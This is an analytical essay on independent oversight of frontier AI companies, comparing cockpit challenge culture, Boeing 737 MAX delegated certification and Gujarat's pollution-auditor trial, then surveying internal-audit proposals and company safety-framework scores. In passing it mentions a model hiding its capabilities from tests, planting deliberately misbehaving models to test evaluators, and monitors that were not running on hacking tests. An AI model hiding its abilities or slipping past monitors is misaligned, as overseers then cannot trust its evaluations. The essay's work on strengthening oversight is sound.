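CRM leaves safety decisions with the captain, who has final authority over the aircraft under US rules and may reject a first officer's objection after hearing it. The first officer takes the controls only in immediate danger, when the captain is not responding or may be incapacitated. Otherwise, the first officer's job is done once the captain understands the problem.

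First officers can challenge a captain more easily because monitoring is part of their job. The NTSB counted a failure to challenge as an error, just as it counted mishandling the aircraft. A captain therefore has less reason to take a challenge as disloyalty. This duty also protects first officers better than AI company staff are protected, since those staff have only a right to object.

Captains can also defer too much. At Detroit in December 1990, a captain taxiing in poor visibility relied on a first officer who had falsely claimed to know the airport. The first officer directed him onto the wrong taxiways, and their plane ended up on an active runway, where an airliner taking off struck it. The NTSB described "a virtual reversal of roles". A junior can be confident and wrong, so a captain has to check what a challenger says before acting on it.

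### How far an AI company resembles a cockpit

Launching a model on schedule when it should be delayed is most like continuing a landing approach that the captain should have abandoned. Executives absorbed in a launch could overlook a slower danger, as the captain of flight 173 did, and staff who depend on them for promotion have the same reasons for silence that aircrew gave Bienefeld and Grote.

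But the captain and first officer are both on the plane and both want to land safely, so they mostly disagree about facts, and a clear warning can settle the matter. An AI company's leaders may understand a warning and still accept the risk, since much of the harm could fall on outsiders while the company earns the revenue. Training people to speak more clearly won't resolve that conflict of interest, which junior staff also have if they own shares.

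AI staff also have nothing as reliable as a fuel gauge. The crew of flight 173 could have settled the argument by dividing the pounds of fuel left by the pounds burned per minute. No instrument measures how likely a model is to deceive its users, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A junior who is worried about a model often has only a few odd transcripts and a judgement that a more experienced colleague can dispute.

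Pilots find out quickly who was right, and a false alarm during a landing usually means flying one more circuit of the airport. A false alarm about an AI model could delay its release by weeks, and if the company never releases the model, people may never learn whether the alarm was false. Challengers at an AI company therefore get little chance to improve their judgement or earn a reputation for being right.

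Airlines have also agreed in advance on what counts as an error. At set heights during an approach, the plane's speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within stated limits, or the crew should abandon the landing. The first officer only has to report that the plane is outside those limits. OpenAI has a similar rule that teams should pause work if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, but most judgements about whether a model is safe enough have no such limit. An AI company that wanted junior challengers to be effective could start by writing more rules like this, so that a junior can point to a number instead of questioning an executive's judgement.

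The company could also borrow the NTSB's idea of deliberate mistakes. Staff could plant a serious flaw in a practice risk report, then see whether junior reviewers find it and raise it, and what their managers do next. Unlike a pilot, a reviewer doesn't have to respond within minutes, so the company could ask for written objections and require written answers. Exercises like this would show whether challenges reach the person who decides, but they would not give juniors any power over a leader who has understood the objection and wants to launch anyway.

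## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the company's own safety staff

Some Boeing employees act on behalf of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and can refuse to approve a design their employer wants to sell. This gives them more power than a first officer, who can object to a captain's decision but normally can't overrule it. The FAA relied heavily on these employees when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. At least one employee acting for the FAA had raised concerns inside Boeing about the flight-control software involved in both crashes, but had not told the FAA.

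### Why the FAA delegates

Airlines can't fly passengers in a new model until the FAA has certified its design. Congress first allowed the government to delegate parts of this work in the 1920s, and Boeing has held its present authority since 2009, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel. Boeing employs and pays the authorised representatives who do this work, but the law treats them as separate from the company while they do it. They must follow the FAA's policies, and Boeing must protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

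Delegation gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire. An engineer who has worked on flight controls for years is likely to understand them better than an official who sees only the paperwork. Most aviation authorities delegate for this reason, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

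The FAA also has too few people to review Boeing's new aircraft fully by itself, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Only 24 of those were engineers, and they had to cover five families of airliner. Delegation presumably saves time too, since a design approved inside Boeing doesn't have to wait for one of those engineers. Even with delegation, the MAX took almost five years to certify.

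The international team thought the FAA could safely delegate a great deal if it stayed closely enough involved. But that requires the FAA to know which parts of a design are dangerous enough that it should examine them itself.

### How the software got through

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when it shouldn't.

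The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to report it.

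In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan, and the committee again found no evidence that the FAA heard about it.

Boeing then made the software more dangerous. It had designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let it move the tail further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

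Boeing's safety analysis did not keep up with the redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, which dealt only with high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E, but the reviewers saw no documented safety analysis of anything after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, and that repeated activations of the software were no worse than one because it assumed pilots would correct the plane's trim after each.

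Yet Boeing's own safety staff did notice the danger. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA.

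Both problems occurred on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The day before, a third pilot in the cockpit of the same plane recognised a similar problem and told the crew how to cut power to the tail control. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, MCAS activated four times.

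The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But two other official reviews also found that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS.

### Pressure on the authorised representatives

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing reported an internal survey of its authorised representatives. Among respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Bloomberg reported that the sample covered people working on a range of airliners, not only the MAX, and that an individual gave the results to Congress after Boeing did not include them in the documents it handed over.

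The respondents said workload and schedule were major causes of the pressure, according to Business Insider. More than 80% were confident that procedures existed to deal with it, but an employee can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do so. The survey can't show that anyone approved an unsafe design because of pressure, and those who responded may have differed from those who didn't.

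Boeing's procedures also discouraged direct contact with the FAA. Representatives had to try to resolve any difficulty inside Boeing's delegated organisation first. They could approach the FAA directly only with technical questions about an approved way of meeting a rule, and they had to give the organisation a summary of the conversation. OpenAI's rules have a similar weakness, because Apollo must involve the company if an unapproved employee approaches it.

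Representatives who did reach the FAA could not count on its support. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including one about protecting the 787 from lightning. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns.

### Two approvals based on the same information

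The FAA was supposed to catch what Boeing's own staff missed or failed to report. But most of what it knew about MCAS came from Boeing, and that information was incomplete. Boeing had scattered its description of the software across several documents, many of them updated versions of papers for the previous 737. The summary of the hazard analysis that the FAA received left out its important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design.

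The FAA at first kept the approval of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. The international reviewers could not work out how the FAA's staff and Boeing chose which items to put before the agency. Other authorities choose items that are critical, new or similar to something that has caused trouble before. The reviewers thought MCAS should have counted as new, but Boeing had decided not to describe it that way. Boeing's account therefore affected both what the FAA knew and which items it reviewed.

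The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA both gave their approval, but the FAA's added little protection because the agency had no separate evidence that might have contradicted Boeing's.

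The international team believed that direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. This is plausible, because a question about the system's reliance on a single sensor might have been enough. But the FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, and some engineers in its Boeing office had limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX. More involvement would have worked only if the FAA had sent people able to spot the problem.

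Even if the FAA had run its own tests, it might not have been independent of Boeing. When the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it used a simulator to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### The reform law and what the 2024 panel found

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. Supervisors may not interfere with authorised representatives' work. Congress also told the FAA to pay more attention to human factors and to require manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures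 for finding and controlling hazards.

The disclosure rule directly addresses what went wrong with MCAS, but the FAA still relies on the manufacturer to recognise and report what is critical. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published two months after the law passed, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious risk at Boeing.

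Conditions for the representatives improved slowly. In a 2019 Boeing survey, 44% reported undue pressure. In the next one, 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had got worse, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. About 24% expressed some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. In a 2021 letter quoted in The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, an FAA official wrote that Boeing's culture "appears to hamper" open communication with the agency, though it was unclear how many employees the FAA had interviewed.

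The law also required an FAA expert panel, which published its report in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing had moved management of the representatives away from its design teams, which reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who goes on unpaid leave first, and some representatives still reported to their old supervisors.

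Employees also doubted that Boeing's anonymous reporting system was really anonymous. They preferred to tell their managers, but a manager could then be investigating a complaint from within his or her own chain of command. FAA staff described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting either.

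The panel depended on Boeing for documents and access, and some employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. But the panel could compare the employees' statements with union surveys and with what FAA staff told it. The FAA had not been able to make this kind of comparison for Boeing's account of MCAS.

The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to support the representatives' decisions had worked, but Boeing provided none. The panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the measures' effect. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but that "there is more work to do", according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final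 Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### How a second check can make things worse

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether anyone measures how well an internal check works. The figures are invented, not estimates for Boeing or the FAA. Suppose two checkers review every design, each misses a danger 20% of the time when working alone, and a warning from either is enough to stop the design.

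If the checkers are fully independent, each is as likely to spot a danger the other missed as any other danger. If each misses 20% of dangers, both will miss 4% (20% of 20%).

Now suppose the second checker repeats the first one's verdict in half of cases, and that these cases are no harder or easier than the rest. Together they miss 20% of dangers in that half and 4% in the other half, where they still work independently. The average is 12%, so the second checker adds only half the protection it appears to.

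Finally, suppose something disables the first checker and nobody tells the second. In half of cases, the second checker is waiting for a warning that can't come, so every danger passes. In the other half, it does its own work and misses 20%, so 60% of dangers pass overall.

| Arrangement | Dangers that pass |
|---|---|
| One working checker | 20% |
| Two independent checkers | 4% |
| Two checkers, the second repeating the first in half of cases | 12% |
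| The same pair with the first disabled and nobody aware of it | 60% |

The second checker is as skilled in the last row as in the others, but it no longer looks at half the designs. If it knew that the first checker had failed, it could examine every design itself, and the share of dangers that pass would fall from 60% to 20%. Without that knowledge, 28% of dangers would still pass even if the second checker relied on the first in only 10% of cases. In the original example, if the first checker were out of action without anyone noticing for more than a sixth of the time, the pair would on average miss more dangers than one working checker would alone.

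Real checks rarely fail so completely. In 2016 Boeing's representatives were still working and asking good questions, and the FAA did some checking of its own. But the FAA had organized its work assuming that serious concerns would reach it, and when none did, it took that as a reason to check other things instead.

Before relying on an internal check, a company or regulator therefore needs to know whether anyone would notice if it stopped working. A good record isn't enough to show this. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitors raised no alarm about its hacking tests because they weren't running on those tests. The FAA could have picked some of the representatives' approvals at random and repeated the work from the original test data. It could also have tracked how often the representatives questioned or refused a design, and investigated any drop. The easiest test would have been to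 ask each representative, with no Boeing manager present, what concerns they had raised that year and what had happened to those concerns.

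## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: changing who pays the outside checker

In 1996 Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a system in which factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2009, four economists and the state's pollution regulator began a two-year trial that changed who paid the auditors at about half the factories. A second team also repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported that false readings fell by about 80% and that the factories then polluted less. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, whom AI companies still choose and sometimes pay.

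### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system because ordinary inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits. Each year, an auditor visited a factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court had thought about conflicts of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could ban an auditor for a false report and close a factory that did not file an audit report.

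But the factories still decided whom to hire, so auditors had a reason to be known as lenient. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

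### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 factories that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers allocated auditors to factories at random, and each factory had to use the one it was given.
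- **Central payment:** A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Repeat measurements:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

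Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with a second team's findings under both systems.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one just under the limit, because it would make the factory look compliant without making it stand out.

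Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, which would be about 60 milligrams per litre on one common measure of organic waste, or twice the legal limit. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

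The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, which gave factories slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

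The researchers estimated the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300, but they called these numbers far from definitive. They also warned that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Why nobody can credit the payment alone

The researchers in the Gujarat trial changed four things at once and had too few factories to test each one separately. The trial therefore doesn't show that stopping companies from paying their own auditors is enough to make the auditors tell the truth.

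They also had good reasons to expect the parts to depend on one another. If the fund had paid auditors more but nobody had repeated their measurements, the auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers. Repeat measurements would have had less effect if factories could still choose their auditors, since auditors known to be lenient would have kept winning business. And an auditor who was assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees still couldn't have afforded to do the work.

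The evidence on the accuracy payments is weaker. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the payments began. But the researchers introduced them for every auditor in the new system at once, at the start of the second year, so something else that changed then could have contributed to the rise.

The reform depended on measurements that someone else could repeat. The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same chimney or outlet, using the same methods as the auditors. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but an auditor could not credibly explain readings that were consistently lower than the colleges'.

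### How AI companies choose and fund their evaluators

METR already avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat because it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Its money comes from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, other donors, and, in small part, a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

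But METR still needs the companies to let it in. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier post, listed the companies' willingness to give access among the factors that would determine whether METR could do more of this work. It also said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Even if a fund paid for METR's work, a company could refuse it access the next time, just as a company in Gujarat could withhold an auditor's next fee.

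Anthropic chose a very different organisation, the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It announced the partnership on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's tasks include assessing models' alignment, testing their safeguards and trying to make them misbehave. Anthropic pays for this work directly.

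Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's success. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture to help other companies use its Claude models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on them. If Faculty's findings delayed a new Claude model, another part of Accenture would have less to sell.

OpenAI also picks its own assessors and negotiates different terms with each. In many cases it approves the members of their teams, Mother Jones reported. It had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cited. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That is a good sign about Goodfire, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it examines if its owners might one day sell to that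 company.

### The open letter and the companies' case

In their open letter, dated the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, the evaluators also called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quoted the letter's minimum conditions for the organisations that do this work. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern these organisations, which should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

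Accenture probably could not meet the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed to the same conflict of interest. Faculty's staff may well be honest and capable, but the condition exists so that the public doesn't have to guess whether they are.

But these conditions would not have been enough in Gujarat. An auditor who charged a factory a flat fee and had no other business with it could still have written a lenient report in the hope of being rehired the next year. To remove that incentive, someone other than the factory had to choose the auditor.

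Anthropic defends paying Accenture by saying that the work is urgent and no better source of money exists yet, and that in the long term governments or a pooled fund should pay. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported that, until then, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

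This is a reasonable case for a temporary arrangement. Refusing all company money until a public fund exists could mean years with very few evaluators. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and it could survive losing one client more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main funder. But Accenture expects to invest at least $1 billion of its own money in this work. It presumably hopes to earn that back, and its most likely customers are AI companies that can choose a different evaluator.

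Companies want to choose their own evaluators partly because they fear leaks to rivals. Anthropic also says that new evaluators first have to learn how its models operate, according to Reuters. These are good reasons to let a company object to a particular evaluator on security grounds, but they don't require letting the company choose the evaluator.

The law may not solve this problem soon. From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If "commission" means that developers choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will require audits on much the same terms as Gujarat did in 1996.

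### Small evaluators beside very large companies

Anthropic and Accenture have each promised at least $1 billion over five years, which is large for this field. Anthropic's share comes to about $200 million a year. Reuters described the leading AI companies as seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars, and $200 million is 0.02% of one trillion. OpenAI reportedly considered paying at least five times as much for Goodfire as the minimum Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation over the five years.

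Most other evaluators are small nonprofits working beside a multitrillion-dollar industry, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model. A group with a handful of staff can't easily turn down a company's terms, because there are only a few companies to study and the others may not offer better terms.

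There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, and METR has repeatedly published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The size of the improvement in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to how much AI evaluations would improve under similar rules. But even if every evaluator is honest, a company that chooses its own can pick a group that studies a less awkward question, and over time such groups will get more work and grow faster.

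### Which parts AI companies could copy

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. AI companies could pay into it in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and an independent administrator could pay the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a similar idea. As in Gujarat, the payment would have to cover the full cost of a proper evaluation. For AI, that includes computing power, which evaluators now often get free from the company they are examining.

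Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI companies. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that all did the same job, but the few organisations able to examine a frontier model specialise in different things. A group that studies biological weapons can't take over a study of whether models deceive their developers. Each group also needs time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for fields where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client. An outside body could still choose between the two or three groups qualified for a given question and keep the chosen group in place for a few years. The company would have to admit that group, as factories had to admit their assigned auditors in the trial.

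Some of an AI evaluator's work can be repeated almost exactly. In one respect it is easier to repeat than a pollution reading, because a saved version of a model stays the same while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests, check whether the monitors were switched on during a given week, or compare a public statement with the internal document behind it. METR did this kind of check when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's August report.

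The overall judgement about risk is different, because no instrument gives the right answer. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said that testing a system or a group of agents instead of one model adds more sources of variation: "It's a mess." If METR calls a risk low and a second team calls it high, the disagreement is useful to know about, but it doesn't show which team is wrong.

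For this reason, paying evaluators for accuracy on these judgements would probably do harm. Those who earned more for matching a second team would learn to predict the conventional opinion, and the one group that noticed something new would lose money for reporting it.

Planted problems might partly make up for the lack of a meter. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Researchers can already train models to misbehave in known ways. An independent body could slip such a model, or a falsified set of logs, into an evaluator's work and record how often the evaluator noticed. This would measure skill at finding the kinds of failure people have thought of, and a real failure might look quite different. But it would give the public some evidence of an evaluator's ability that didn't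 come from the evaluator or the company.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a factory on the basis of an honest report. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. Factories that faced only mild penalties hardly changed, even when their auditors told the truth. The White House document that AI companies signed in September 2026 relies on voluntary steps, and METR's reports carry no automatic penalty. A company embarrassed by a bad report may still change its plans, especially if customers or investors are paying attention.

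## Plans for permanent checks: internal audit units, outside auditors and a standards body

No law requires Anthropic to keep METR's six evaluators in its offices, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers only four months. Researchers, companies and politicians have proposed longer-lasting checks, including audit units inside the companies, a profession of outside auditors and a common standards body. By early December 2026 the largest companies had promised some of these checks and a few related laws were in force, but very little in those promises or laws would let a checker stop a release.

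### An audit unit that reports to the board

Internal audit is the last of the three lines of defence. Its staff work for the company but are independent of the managers they check. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains how it would differ from a safety team. The executive in charge of risk tells the board how dangerous the company's models are, and the head of internal audit advises the board how far to trust that account, including whether the method behind it is flawed. The head of internal audit therefore reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

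Schuett gave several reasons why a company's own tests might mislead its board. Staff may not have tested for some dangerous abilities. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. The people who run the tests often built the model, and they may play down a bad result without meaning to. A model might also hide what it can do. Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on staff discussions of the results, and challenge convenient interpretations.

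Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Pausing a model because its safeguards are inadequate would be extremely costly, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggested that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to find out whether people treat the policy as a formality.

Some of this work is simple and requires no special knowledge of how models work. For example, an auditor could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its hacking tests by comparing a list of tests with a list of monitors.

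Schuett also thought internal audit could be a contact point for worried employees. An engineer could describe a confidential model to the unit without taking secrets outside the company, and the unit could report to the board without asking a manager's permission. This arrangement might have suited the researchers OpenAI dismissed after they talked to outsiders.

Studies from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Nobody has studied the effect of internal audit at a frontier AI company.

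### Scope, staffing and frequency

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out the practical choices. They divided the possible scope into three levels:

- **Models:** whether the tests for dangerous abilities are valid and the safeguards work. These audits give the most direct evidence, but they go out of date fastest and are the most likely to hold up a release.
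- **Systems:** whether the company can protect a model's weights, control who uses unreleased models, and detect and respond to an incident. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of this.
- **Governance:** whether the right people made a decision with the right information. These audits are the cheapest, and their findings last longest.

Auditing only governance would be a mistake. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents but left a known software flaw unpatched before its 2017 data breach. An auditor who read only the procedures could have given Equifax a good report.

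A company can employ all its internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees learn how the company works, and secrets stay inside. Outsiders look more independent and bring specialist skills, but they may also sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues preferred a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. The most sensitive material could go to the head of audit alone. They also wanted people who move from a safety team to wait before auditing controls they helped design.

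A company can change how much of its internal audit it outsources as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced the work in 2018, later shared it with outsiders, and was doing most of it in-house by 2024.

Internal auditors normally follow a board-approved plan covering about twelve months and review high-risk areas once a year. That is slow for an industry that released a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures used by Gomez and colleagues. They thought annual audits would suit governance and the more stable systems. For models and fast-changing systems, they suggested more frequent audits after serious incidents, special reviews lasting six to eight weeks, and some continuous automated checks.

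Even a special review would be far too slow for a decision like Anthropic's on Mythos Preview, which took 24 hours. Auditors could have contributed only by examining the procedure beforehand, such as by asking whether a one-day test could catch failures that appear in long working sessions.

### Friction, capture and a shortage of people

Schuett acknowledged that executives and senior researchers may find internal auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and may resist them if they fear an audit will expose flaws in their work. Audits can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thought internal auditors would still have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months more.

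Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. To counter this, Schuett proposed using external auditors as well. This helps if the external auditors examine the evidence themselves, but if they rely on an audit unit under management's influence to tell them where to look, they could repeat the FAA's mistake with Boeing.

The benefits of an internal audit unit depend heavily on whom the company hires. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and internal audit has traditionally focused on finance. A company preparing to sell shares might therefore build a competent audit unit that checks its accounts but hardly looks at its models.

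An audit unit also depends on the board it reports to, because the auditors cannot stop a launch if directors receive a damning report and do nothing. More reports may not help. Schuett warned of "assurance fatigue", when a board gets so many uncoordinated reports from different checkers that it misses the gaps between them.

### What twelve companies had promised

Few AI companies had committed to permanent checks like these by the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on each of 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores.

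The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The scores on auditing and board oversight varied much more:

| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less | 25% |
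| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less | 12% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its policy is subject to independent internal audit, but it was unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedure. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but these covered procedure, not whether the safeguards worked. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

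The scores are based on what a company wrote down rather than what it does. OpenAI's 90% for board oversight reflects a clear description of its Safety and Security Committee, which has never publicly stopped a release. A company with a zero may have auditors it didn't mention. SaferAI, which produced the study, had also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati AI company that did well on several criteria. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for every score so that readers could disagree.

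Governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each point would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggested that the gap is a problem of adoption, because banks and nuclear operators have long known how to run audit units and risk committees. Methods for measuring the risk from a frontier model are harder to copy from other industries.

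Anthropic's scores are out of date. In February 2026 it replaced the policy the researchers had assessed, and the new version dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. Since then it has disclosed a board committee on safety and risk and given up any veto over what METR's embedded team publishes. A new assessment might therefore give Anthropic a lower score for its promises about its own conduct and a higher score for oversight by others.

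### Auditing the whole company

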